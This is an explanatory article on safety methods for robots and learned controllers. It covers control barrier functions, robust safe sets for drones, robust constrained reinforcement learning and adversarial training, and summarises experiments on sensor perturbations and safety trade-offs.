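A set of states is forward invariant if a machine that starts in the set stays in it. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou, 2023) connects modern methods to an older result by the mathematician Nagumo. Roughly, a machine can't leave a set if it moves inwards or along the boundary whenever it is on the boundary. But a controller that acts only at the boundary would have to stop a moving robot instantly.

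A control barrier function spreads the braking out. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In its simplest form, the condition is that the controller can always find a command that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The machine may approach the boundary quickly while h is large, but must slow down as h shrinks. If h reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so the safe set is forward invariant.

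For a robot at distance x from a wall, the safe set is x ≥ 0 and we can take h = x. The motors give the robot a velocity u, which is positive when it moves away from the wall. A slope or a gust of wind adds an unwanted velocity d, so that

ẋ = u + d

Without a disturbance, the condition becomes u ≥ −αx. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 metres away, up to 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away, and not at all once it touches the wall. A robot that always approaches at the maximum allowed speed covers about 63 per cent of the remaining distance each second and never reaches the wall.

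Engineers often put such a condition into a safety filter, a program that sits between a robot's main controller and its motors. The main controller proposes a velocity, and the filter passes it on unchanged if it satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest velocity that does. The main controller can be of any kind, including a neural network that nobody fully understands.

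### What a disturbance does to the guarantee

Suppose d can be as large as 0.1 m/s in either direction. The rule u ≥ −αx, which we call the nominal rule, does not account for d. If the robot approaches the wall as fast as this rule allows while a steady push adds 0.1 m/s in the same direction, then ẋ = −x − 0.1. A robot that starts a metre away hits the wall after about 2.4 seconds, at 0.1 m/s. If the "wall" is only a line on the floor, the robot drifts on towards a point 10 cm past it, where its motors cancel the push.

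Kolathaya and Ames use input-to-state safety to describe this kind of limited failure. The original safe set is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance no larger than δ, the slightly larger set

h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0

is forward invariant. The function γ is zero when δ is zero and grows as δ grows. For the wall, γ(δ) = δ/α, which gives the 10 cm. The name is easy to misread, because a machine with this property may leave the original safe set. The guarantee limits how far it can go.

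Some safe controllers don't have even this limit. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of the system ẋ = −x + x²u, which is safe while x is at most 2. Doing nothing, u = 0, keeps it safe in the absence of disturbances, but this controller isn't robust. If a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u and the system starts at x = 2, x grows without bound. When the controller applies u = −x² instead, the same disturbance can't push x beyond 2.25.

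To keep the robot off the wall altogether, we can add the largest possible push to the rule:

u ≥ −αx + 0.1

For any disturbance within the limit, ẋ is now at least −αx, so the robot never crosses the boundary. This robust rule is the same as the nominal rule with the boundary moved 10 cm in front of the wall. Engineers can therefore calculate the size of the buffer, which they used to guess. In calm conditions, though, the robot still stops 10 cm short of the wall, even though it doesn't need the buffer.

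Ten centimetres may not matter beside a wall, but it does in a doorway with 8 cm of clearance on each side of the robot. If each doorpost counts as a wall and α = 1, a robot in the exact middle must move away from both posts at 0.02 m/s or more, because −0.08 + 0.1 = 0.02, and no command can do that. Shifting to one side doesn't help, because it relaxes one requirement and tightens the other by the same amount.

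In theory, a larger α solves the problem. The robot stops 0.1/α metres from each post in calm conditions, so the two rules are compatible whenever α is at least 1.25 per second. At α = 2 the distance is 5 cm, which leaves a 6 cm wide lane where the robot may stand still.

| Rule | Near a wall, in calm | Near a wall, with a steady push towards it | In the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, α = 1 | Approaches the wall | Up to 10 cm past the boundary | Has a solution, but the robot can hit a post |
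| Robust, α = 1 | Stops 10 cm short | Approaches the wall | No solution |
| Robust, α = 2 | Stops 5 cm short | Approaches the wall | Has a solution |

The motors have to be strong enough, however. A robot that approaches as fast as the nominal rule allows must brake at α²x, which at 1 metre from a wall is 1 m/s² for α = 1 and 4 m/s² for α = 2. At the post itself, the robot must be able to move away at 0.1 m/s whatever α is. Almubarak and colleagues regard having to choose α in advance as a pitfall of the method, since a poor choice can leave the controller with no command that satisfies the condition.

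In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Alan, Taylor and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated system. With a disturbance of up to 3 units, making the safety correction ten times as strong cut the guaranteed limit on overshoot from 2.25 units to 0.225, but also pushed the system much deeper into the safe set than its task required. They proposed a correction that is strong near the boundary and weaker further inside, and applied it to a cruise controller for a heavy truck.

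### Safety as a game against the wind

With α = 1, the robust rule excludes the doorway even for a robot that could get through, because the rule requires caution too early. If the robot's motors can move it sideways at 0.1 m/s or more, it can wait until it reaches a post and then push back. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) avoid this problem in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* by directly calculating the states from which a robot can stay safe.

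Fisac and colleagues start with a constraint set, which contains every state that isn't a failure, such as all heights between the floor and the ceiling. They define the safe set as the largest robust controlled invariant set within it. A robust controlled invariant set is a set of states that some controller can keep the robot inside under any disturbance within a given bound. A drone half a metre above the floor satisfies the constraint, but it is outside the safe set if it is falling too fast to stop before hitting the floor.

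To find that set, they treat the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance. The score of a flight is the robot's smallest margin from the edge of the constraint set, and it is negative if the robot ever leaves the set. The controller tries to maximize the score, and the disturbance tries to minimize it. For each starting state, a value function V gives the score when both sides play perfectly. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. Real wind is not an opponent, but a controller that can keep the robot within the constraint set in the worst possible wind can also do so in any other wind within the bound.

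In the doorway, the whole gap is safe if the motors can move the robot sideways at 0.1 m/s or more. Otherwise, the safe set is empty, because an opponent who keeps pushing in one direction will eventually drive the robot into a post, wherever it starts.

The value function also provides a safety filter, which lets the robot do whatever its learning algorithm proposes while V is positive and overrides it with the best defensive command when V reaches zero. The main drawback is computation, because standard methods calculate V on a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond five or six variables (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025, *From Space to Time*). Reinforcement learning has two related ideas: the constrained decision problem, which limits a measured cost, and the robust decision problem, which assumes the worst model in a set.

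### Too wide a bound, or too narrow

The safe set in this game depends on the assumed size of the disturbance. As an invented example, suppose a drone can brake a fall at 5 m/s² in still air. It needs 0.4 metres of height to stop from 2 m/s. If its designers allow for a downward disturbance of 1.5 m/s², only 3.5 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and the drone needs 0.57 metres. If they allow for 4 m/s², it needs 2 metres, most of the height of an ordinary room. If they allow for more than 5 m/s², no height is enough and the safe set is empty, even if the air is always still.

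If the designers assume too little disturbance, the calculated safe set includes states from which the real drone can't recover. The proof may still be correct, but only for a drone flying in calmer air. Fisac and colleagues note that underestimating the disturbance can void all safety guarantees.

They tested both problems on small four-rotor drones. In the first test, they assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction and gave the learning algorithm no initial skill. The drone immediately went into free fall, and the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about a minute, the drone was roughly following its planned path, and it never crashed. The filter slowed the learning at first because the algorithm could learn little about its own commands while the filter was overriding them.

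In the second test, the drone estimated the disturbance from its own flight data. After 10 seconds, it had calculated a new safe set that was too large. A separate check compared the disturbances the drone measured with the bound it had assumed. When the measurements came close to that bound, the filter took over and kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the drone calculated a safe set between the first two in size and could fly low again.

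In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan that they had left out of the model. The assumed bound, 2 m/s² in either direction, had been more than enough until then. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight when the check was on. The version of the check they used guarantees only that the drone is probably safe at its current state, so the flight is better evidence than the theory that the check works.

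### Learning the bound

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to keep the bound as small as the evidence allows. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (Kim and Sloth, 2025) starts with a range of possible values for an unknown property of the robot or its task, and discards the values that each new measurement rules out.

The same idea would get our robot through the doorway. Suppose the push is constant and the robot's sensor can be wrong by at most 0.02 m/s. If the sensor reads 0.05 m/s to the right, the true push is between 0.03 and 0.07 m/s. The robot can steer left at 0.05 m/s to offset the middle of that range and keep a margin of only 0.02 m/s, so it can satisfy the rules for both posts at α = 1. But if the wind turns while the robot is between the posts, the range is no longer valid and the guarantee fails.

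Tonkens and colleagues deal with wind that changes from place to place, as it does between tall buildings. Their filter estimates how long the drone has before the wind could reach its maximum, assuming that the wind is as strong as the latest measurement and will keep growing at the fastest rate recently observed. The drone must always be able to get back to a fallback region, such as the open air above the buildings, within that time. If the maximum were 2 units, the current wind 0.5 units and the growth 0.3 units per second, the drone would have 5 seconds to get back.

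They compared this with two simpler methods in 50 simulated flights through randomly generated winds. One method assumed the strongest wind everywhere, and the other assumed the currently measured wind would not change.

| Method | Flights with a safety violation | Average closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Current wind assumed to last | 96% | 1.09 |
| Strongest wind assumed everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
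| Adaptive, value function calculated on a grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Adaptive, value function learned by a neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

The drone that assumed the strongest wind was perfectly safe, largely because it often stayed in its starting area. The adaptive method got closest to the goals with almost no violations, but only when the researchers could calculate the value function on a grid. With a learned value function, violations rose to 34 per cent, and the researchers attribute most of that increase to errors in the function.

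Real drones had too many variables for a grid, so the researchers used the learned version. It had no crashes in five flights, while the method that assumed constant wind crashed in four of five. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a method that fails in 34 per cent of flights would still complete five without a failure about one time in eight. The researchers also simulated the wind by altering the drones' position readings, because the drones were too sensitive to real gusts.

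In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38-gram drone in a figure of eight around two obstacles in a real wind of 7.6 m/s. A small neural network learns the disturbance during the flight, and a method called conformal prediction estimates how wrong the network might be. The method sets a bound that contains a chosen share of the network's recent errors, giving the newest ones the most weight. The filter restricts the drone more while the errors are large and less as the network improves.

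The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and it depends on assumptions about how abruptly the disturbance and the drone's path can change. In simulations, Pan and colleagues aimed for a bound that contains the true disturbance with at least 60 per cent probability. This probability applies to the bound at a given moment, and the filter relies on a new bound many times a minute, so the figure alone doesn't give the chance that a whole flight will be safe. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) addresses this by limiting the probability of leaving the safe set over a fixed number of steps, and includes a version that estimates the distribution of disturbances from data.

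Researchers can also learn the barrier function from data. *V-OCBF* (2025) does this with recorded demonstrations, without a known model of the robot. The method reduced safety violations in simulation, but the paper acknowledges that the learned barrier isn't formally verified and that the training doesn't prepare it for worst-case disturbances. Learning the barrier therefore lets engineers use the method on more robots, but without the proof that made barrier functions attractive.

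### Choosing the safe set

These methods require someone to decide which states should count as safe. In El Mabsout's oven, the limit of 400 °F comes from a judgement about what heat does to the components. In Kim and Sloth's work, the "safe" set for a polishing robot is a range of contact forces that gives an even finish, and a force outside that range produces a badly polished part. The mathematics is the same as for a robot that must not crush someone's hand, because forward invariance applies to any set, whether or not leaving it causes harm.

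Forward invariance also doesn't measure risk, which depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Crossing the boundary by a millimetre counts as the same violation as crossing it by a metre, however often either would happen. Input-to-state safety measures how far a machine can stray, and probabilistic methods estimate how likely it is to stray, but neither measures the resulting harm. A ten-centimetre error may be harmless on a warehouse floor but could kill someone if made with a surgical tool. Engineers have to assess that harm separately, usually through hazard analysis. A safe set defined only by distance from walls would still allow a robot to run over someone's foot.

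## What happens when a learned policy is safe but not robust?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. At each step, the machine receives an observation, such as a camera image, and its policy, usually a neural network, chooses an action. The action changes the surroundings and produces a number called the reward. Li (2022) explains in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* that the reward doesn't show whether the action was the right choice, and that the aim is to maximise the total reward over the long run, not just the next one.

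A delivery robot rewarded only for speed will cut across a playground if that is the quickest way, because its training does not account for harm. Researchers therefore often add a safety limit to the training, but a policy that stays within the limit in ordinary tests can break it badly when the robot's sensors are slightly wrong.

### Three versions of the problem

Let J(π, P) be the expected total reward of a policy π under a model P of the robot and its surroundings. Let C(π, P) be its expected total cost, where cost measures harmful events separately from reward. Designers usually train with a nominal model P₀, their best guess about the world.

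In a constrained decision problem, the policy must earn as much as it can while its cost stays under a limit d:

maximise J(π, P₀) over π, subject to C(π, P₀) ≤ d

In a robust decision problem, the designers choose a set 𝒫 of possible models and judge each policy by its reward under the worst of them:

maximise [the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in 𝒫] over π

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes the combination, in which the policy must also meet the limit under every model in the set:

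maximise [the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in 𝒫] over π, subject to C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in 𝒫

Brunke and colleagues defined the first two problems side by side in 2021 but reviewed research on each under a separate heading. They distinguish three levels of safety. At the highest, a robot is guaranteed to respect its constraints at every moment. At the middle level, it respects them with a stated probability. At the lowest, training only encourages the robot to respect them, for example by limiting how much it violates them on average. They place research on both problems at the lowest level.

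A policy limited to an average of one violation per trip still meets that limit if it commits a hundred violations on every hundredth trip and none on the others. A control barrier function, by contrast, restricts the robot's actions at every moment.

### Three routes across a city

Suppose a delivery robot must pick one of three routes, A, B or C, and keep to it. The nominal model describes dry weather. The set of models also includes one for rain, which raises the risk of an accident on every route and lowers the reward on routes A and B. The city tolerates a 1 per cent risk of an accident per trip.

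| Route | Reward, dry | Reward, rain | Risk, dry | Risk, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.8% | 6% |
| B | 9 | 8 | 3% | 4% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Route A solves the constrained problem because it has the highest reward among the routes that meet the limit in dry weather. Route B solves the robust problem because it has the highest reward in rain. Route C solves the combined problem because it is the only route that meets the limit in rain.

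Route A is safe but not robust, because its risk rises to six times the limit when it rains. Route B has a robust reward, but it is unsafe in any weather. El Mabsout lists constrained decision problems among the remedies for policies that work in a simulator but fail in reality. Route A shows that a constraint is not enough if the designers check it only in the simulator.

### Limits and charges

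The designers could also include accidents in the reward. If they subtract a penalty K for each accident, the expected scores in rain are 5 − 0.06K for route A, 8 − 0.04K for route B and 6 − 0.005K for route C. Route C overtakes route B when 0.035K exceeds 2, or when K is above about 57. With a penalty of 100, the scores are −1, 4 and 5.5. The robust problem then selects route C, as the combined problem does, without any safety limit. Whether the robust problem accounts for safety therefore depends partly on whether the designers put the harm in the reward or in a separate limit.

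A penalty and a limit still behave differently when the rewards change. If route B's reward in rain were 20 instead of 8, the penalty would have to exceed 400 before the robot switched to route C. A 1 per cent limit would exclude route B whatever its reward.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that one can rewrite a constrained problem as a special case of a robust one. The usual way to see this is to give each policy the score

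J(π, P₀) − λ(C(π, P₀) − d)

and let an imaginary opponent choose λ, the price of exceeding the limit, as any number from zero upwards. In dry weather, route B is over the limit, so the opponent can push its score down indefinitely by raising λ. Routes A and C are under the limit, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves them with scores of 10 and 6. Route A wins, as in the constrained problem. But this opponent controls only the price and can't make it rain, so the result is robust only in a formal sense.

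Many training methods search for a suitable penalty on risk by raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it while the policy is under the limit. This can fail in the combined problem. Suppose the city opens a fourth route, with a reward of 6.2 and a risk of 0.9 per cent in rain. This route would be the best choice in the combined problem, because it meets the limit and earns more than route C. But no penalty gives it the highest score, because route B scores higher than it for every penalty below 58, and route C does for every penalty above 50.

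In an ordinary constrained problem, a policy that mixes routes B and C can fill this gap. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) notes that such gaps may remain when each policy is evaluated under its own worst-case model.

The worst model for reward may not be the worst model for harm, a further difficulty that Ganguly (2025) describes in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*. Suppose a route has a reward of 4 and an accident risk of 0.2 per cent in deep snow, when the robot crawls along empty streets, but a reward of 8 and a risk of 3 per cent in drizzle. With a penalty of 50 per accident, it scores 3.9 in snow and 6.5 in drizzle. A designer who looks only at the worst score, which is in snow, will miss the greater danger in drizzle. Ganguly's method reduces the worst-case harm while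 the policy exceeds the limit on harm, and otherwise maximises the worst-case reward.

### A car that breaks its limit when its sensors err

In the three-route example, the weather changes. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022; presented at ICLR 2023) studies what happens when the world stays the same but the robot's observations of it are slightly wrong.

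In the experiments, a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" were trained on two tasks. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle, but must stay inside a zone too narrow to contain the whole circle. In both tasks, a robot can earn more reward by breaking the rules.

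The researchers first trained policies with a standard constrained method and no protection against sensor errors. They then altered each observed value slightly, by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. Some errors were the worst they could find for safety, and they chose others to increase the reward. They trained each type of policy five times and tested each trained policy over 50 runs.

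In the Car-Run task, the unprotected policy had an average cost of 0.16 and a reward of 561 without errors. Under errors chosen to increase the cost, the cost rose to 184 and the reward to 625. Errors chosen to increase the reward had almost the same effect. An engineer who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing better.

Reward sometimes fell as cost rose. In Car-Circle, the unprotected car's cost rose from 1.3 to 39 under cost-directed errors and to 89 under reward-directed errors, but its reward also fell by a third or more, which could have alerted an engineer.

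A common robustness test from ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the errors that most change the robot's actions. These errors reduced the reward but often had little effect on safety violations, possibly because a robot that performs its task badly stays away from risky areas. In Car-Circle, they caused fewer violations than random errors did. A test designed around reward can therefore miss the errors that matter most for safety.

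### Why the best policy is easy to push over the limit

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more than the best policy that respects the limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy that respects it can earn more than the best one that does. So if sensor errors make an optimal policy earn more than before, they must also have made it break the limit.

When tempting policies exist, the best policy also sits exactly on the safety limit, with no margin for error. Suppose our delivery robot may now vary its route from day to day, and there is a shortcut with a reward of 14 and a risk of 2.8 per cent in dry weather. If the robot takes route A on nine days out of ten and the shortcut on the tenth, its average reward rises from 10 to 10.4 and its average risk rises from 0.8 per cent to exactly the 1 per cent limit. As long as its average risk is below the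 limit, the robot can increase its reward by taking the shortcut more often.

This statement is about averages and optimal policies, and trained policies only come close to optimal. In Car-Run, though, the legal behaviour that earns the most reward is driving just below the speed limit, where misjudging the car's speed even slightly can make it go too fast.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how much harm a sensor error at a single step can do. The expected cost rises by at most

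2Lε(pC + γC/(1 − γ))

where ε is the largest allowed error, L is how sharply the policy's actions can change when its observation changes, C is the largest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to costs further in the future.

The formula suggests making the policy respond more smoothly, which reduces L, or keeping it further from danger, which reduces p. Smoothness matters far more in the formula when γ is close to 1. If L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 9.9 + 0.1p, so reducing p from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.1. If L = 10, the limit is at least 99, which is nearly useless because the total cost can't exceed 100.

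### Training for reward and training for safety

One defence from ordinary reinforcement learning penalises a policy for changing its actions when its observation changes slightly. Liu and colleagues compared this defence with adversarial training, in which the policy learns while facing the observation errors that most increase its safety violations. They also trained policies with random errors.

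| Task | Training | Reward without errors | Cost under cost-directed errors | Cost under reward-directed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | No defence | 561 | 184 | 184 |
| Car-Run | Random errors | 557 | 184 | 184 |
| Car-Run | Steady actions | 534 | 14 | 12 |
| Car-Run | Cost-directed errors | 506 | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | No defence | 346 | 79 | 79 |
| Drone-Run | Random errors | 343 | 0.04 | 33 |
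| Drone-Run | Steady actions | 339 | 52 | 43 |
| Drone-Run | Cost-directed errors | 263 | 3 | 13 |

In Car-Run, training with random errors gave no protection. The steady-action defence prevented most violations. Training against cost-directed errors prevented nearly all of them but reduced the reward by about 10 per cent.

The drone was harder to protect. Training against cost-directed errors reduced its reward by 24 per cent and still left some violations. Training against reward-directed errors lowered the cost to between 4 and 7, but reduced the reward by 35 per cent. In Drone-Circle, both kinds of adversarial training reduced the drone's reward by about half. The steady-action defence did not help the ant in the Run task. Its cost under cost-directed errors was 71, slightly higher than the unprotected policy's 66.

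These experiments are good evidence that protecting reward and protecting safety are different aims, because a defence can preserve nearly all the reward and still allow many safety violations. They are weaker evidence that adversarial training solves the problem. Liu and colleagues used the same maximum error in training and testing, and they caution that their training takes a lot of computation and may be unstable on more complex problems.

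Researchers have since looked for less demanding ways to build in a safety margin. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, combine a penalty for breaking constraints with a reward for keeping actions varied. A robot that acts somewhat randomly will eventually hit a wall if it drives right beside one, so it learns to stay where it has many safe options. In their experiments, the resulting policies were better at respecting constraints when noise disturbed their actions. The method works entirely through the reward, so it is another case of designers getting robust safety by writing the harm into the reward.

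### From the simulator to the real machine

A policy can also become unsafe when it moves from a simulator to a real robot, because no simulator reproduces friction, motors and weight exactly. Engineers often prepare for this with domain randomization, which means training the policy in many simulators whose properties vary randomly. Brunke and colleagues describe this method as an approximation of the robust decision problem. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method doesn't guarantee safety, partly because it averages the penalty for unsafe behavior over the simulators.

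Suppose a robot trains on four simulated floors, and its risk of falling is 0.2 per cent on three of them and 3 per cent on the fourth. The average is 0.9 per cent, which meets a 1 per cent limit. If the real floor resembles the fourth, the robot's risk is three times the limit.

As and colleagues add a penalty to the cost of each action wherever the simulators disagree about what will happen next:

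penalised cost = cost + λ × disagreement

The policy must keep the penalised cost under the limit, so it avoids actions whose outcome is uncertain. If λ is large enough and the real machine doesn't differ too much from the simulated ones, the real cost also stays under the limit. The policy may also avoid some actions that would have been safe in reality. If every simulator omits the same problem, such as a loose wheel, their predictions may match and still be wrong.

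They tested the method on two physical robot platforms without further training on them. The policies met their safety limits and earned at least as much reward as policies trained with ordinary domain randomization. This is encouraging evidence that the combined approach can work outside simulation without losing much performance. Such evidence is important because Brunke and colleagues had found that much of the work on constrained problems still used rather simple simulated tasks.

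### Sensor errors on a physical robot

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retested the policies that Liu and colleagues had released. It used a new set of harmful errors of up to 0.10, computed without access to the policies' internal workings.

| Training | Cost in Car-Circle | Cost in Drone-Run |
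|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97 | 66 |
| Random errors | 72 | 259 |
| Cost-directed errors | 65 | 108 |
| Reward-directed errors | 67 | 210 |
| Steady actions under cost-directed errors | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the earlier one. Adversarial training helped only a little in Car-Circle, and the adversarially trained policies did worse than the unprotected one in Drone-Run. The larger errors may explain part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues trained the car for errors of up to 0.05 and the drone for errors of up to 0.025. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained policy for each task and defence.

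The steady-action defence succeeded in this test, but a low cost under one set of errors doesn't show that a policy is safe under another. Liu and colleagues had found a cost of 91 for the same kind of policy in Car-Circle, under the smaller errors they used. With the defence, reward without errors also fell in Drone-Run, from 1,137 to 553.

Slower driving also helped. Fan and colleagues tested Car-Run policies that another training method had made more cautious. These earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster policy. They had no violations with errors of up to 0.10. With errors of up to 0.20, their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257. This fits the explanation that the fastest legal policy is fragile because it has no margin.

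Fan and colleagues then ran a small wheeled robot with a camera on an indoor track. They had trained its policy on the robot itself, allowing it to exceed 0.36 m/s in at most 5 per cent of steps. In normal driving it exceeded that speed in 4.2 per cent of steps, close to the limit, as the theory predicts for a well-trained policy.

| Errors in the robot's input | Runs in which it left the track |
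|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Random, up to 0.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful, up to 0.1, computed without access to the policy | 17 of 19 |
| Harmful, up to 0.1, computed with access to the policy | 5 of 5 |
| Random, up to 0.2 | 0 of 9 |
| Harmful, up to 0.2, computed with access to the policy | 9 of 9 |

The result shows that the weakness isn't confined to simulators, but it comes from one policy on one track. The researchers changed the numbers that the robot's software had extracted from the camera image, rather than what the camera saw, so the experiment is closer to an intruder tampering with the software than to dirt on the lens.

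Ordinary sensor noise is closer to the random errors, which the robot coped with. Some natural faults fall in between, because a smeared lens or a badly calibrated sensor can produce similar errors at every step. *TCRL* (2026) proposes worst-case training for constrained policies whose observation errors are linked over time.

The total cost can make a robot that crashes early look safer than it is. In Drone-Circle, Fan and colleagues found that larger errors raised the share of runs that ended early from 4 to 94 per cent. The drone broke its limit more often per step, but its total cost could fall because it flew for fewer steps.

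The definition of cost also leaves out some of the most serious harm. On the physical robot, leaving the track reduced the reward by 10 during training but did not count towards the 5 per cent limit. In a driving simulator Fan and colleagues also used, cost measures only time spent above 10 km/h. Leaving the road or hitting something ends the run but adds no cost, so a car can stay within its safety limit and still crash.

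## Does training a robot's perception to be robust make the robot safer?

Adversarial training makes a robot's perception harder to fool, but it usually also makes it less accurate when nobody is trying to fool it. In the best-known robot experiments, from 2021 and 2022, the robots did worse overall after this training. Some of their mistakes were dangerous, and others only made them less useful. Researchers working with larger models have since reduced the loss of accuracy and sometimes eliminated it, but they mostly measure completed tasks rather than harm.

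### Training on the worst input

In ordinary training, a program adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Each example pairs an input xᵢ, such as a photograph of a hand gesture, with the correct answer yᵢ. The loss L is a number that grows as the answer of the network f gets worse. Adversarial training replaces each input with the worst one nearby:

minimise over θ: the average over i of [the maximum of L(yᵢ, f(x̃)) over all x̃ within ε of xᵢ]

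Suppose a network gives the right gesture a probability of 95 per cent on a photograph, but only 20 per cent on the slightly altered copy it handles worst. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right gesture, so it is 0.05 in ordinary training, which uses the photograph, and 1.6 in adversarial training, which uses the altered copy. Adversarial training therefore corrects a weakness that has little effect on the loss in ordinary training.

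Finding the true worst near-copy usually takes too much computation. Most researchers approximate it with Goodfellow's method for producing adversarial examples, applied once or in several smaller steps. This search can miss the worst case, so it gives no guarantee.

Certified training instead calculates an upper limit on the loss and reduces that limit. One method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of possible values through each layer of the network. The limit is reliable but often too high. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Certified training can therefore make a network more conservative to avoid errors that could never happen.

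### From near-copies to forbidden actions

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, replaced the near-copies with whole regions of inputs in which the network must not give certain answers. They call the method safety-domain training:

minimise over θ: [the average of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) over all examples i] + λ × [the average over all regions Dⱼ of the maximum of L(zⱼ, f(x̃)) over all x̃ in Dⱼ]

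Here zⱼ stands for the acceptable answers in region Dⱼ, and λ sets how much the regions count relative to the ordinary examples. Adversarial training is the special case in which each region contains the near-copies of one example and the term for ordinary examples is absent. With larger regions, a designer can express a rule about harm, such as never driving forward when something is directly ahead.

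They tried both kinds of training on a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network reads the person's gestures from a camera and switches the robot on or off. While the robot is on, a second network turns each laser scan, a list of 541 distances, into one of seven commands, such as "forward", "left backward" or "stay".

The laser network had to avoid driving the robot forward into a nearby object, with four increasingly strict levels of guarantee. The researchers tested each version in seven scenarios and passed it only if the robot manoeuvred correctly throughout.

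| Level | Scans for which the network must not drive forward | Accuracy on held-out scans | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring distances of at most 20 cm, the rest at most 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One distance of at most 20 cm, the rest at most 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One distance of at most 20 cm, the rest at most 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

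The level 1 network failed to get around some boxes and through a narrow hallway. At level 2 the robot also failed to pass through a gate, and at level 3 it couldn't complete even the plain scenario. The guarantee is also limited, because the researchers' regions for levels 1 and 2 exclude any scan in which even one of the other distances is more than 3 metres, and no level restricts driving backwards.

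The gesture network had adversarial training, with changes of up to 1 or 2 steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy on altered training images | Accuracy on ordinary held-out images | Misread gestures in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The last network wasn't robust either. It scored 32.5 per cent on altered images, while always answering "idle" would have scored about 45 per cent, because that share of the images shows no command. The 18 misread gestures therefore resulted from a failed attempt at robustness. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers, which may not have let the network change enough to learn both tasks.

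### Why errors move outside the protected regions

Lechner and his colleagues also prove a theorem about where the errors occur. Training continues until the worst loss in any protected region is at most δ, so the average loss inside the regions is at most δ too. They assume that the average loss on the training examples is at least δ, and that the network does no better than this on new inputs outside the regions. It follows that

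average loss inside the regions ≤ δ ≤ average loss outside the regions

This conclusion adds very little to the assumptions. It also compares two groups of inputs to the same network, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would have produced fewer errors outside the regions. To locate the new errors, the researchers further assume that examples far apart don't affect each other and that retraining alone doesn't change the errors. Any error that safety-domain training adds must then be near the edge of a region.

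For example, suppose the robot must not drive forward when a wall is 19 cm away, but should at 21 cm. The two scans are almost identical, and a network whose output changes gradually will tend to keep the robot from driving forward in both cases. This fits the experiment, in which the level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, near the edge of the regions. Mathias Lechner, the lead author, says in TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* that the theory is limited, and suggests that adversarial training changes how much weight different parts of the data receive.

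### Which results are about safety?

An attacker who altered the scan could make the laser network that passed all seven scenarios choose "forward" even with a large object 10 cm ahead. The networks with a guarantee were immune to this attack. Ordinary training therefore produced the network that was least safe in the worst case, although it was also the most useful.

| Comparison | What it bears on |
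|---|---|
| Scenarios passed by the laser network | Mainly usefulness, since a robot that refuses to enter a hallway fails without hurting anyone |
| "Forward" with an object 10 cm ahead | Safety, if an attacker or a fault can produce such a scan |
| A misread gesture that starts the robot | Safety, because an unexpected start is a hazard |
| A misread gesture that stops the robot | Usefulness, unless it stops somewhere dangerous |
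| A stop gesture that the network misses | Safety, but the researchers did not count these |

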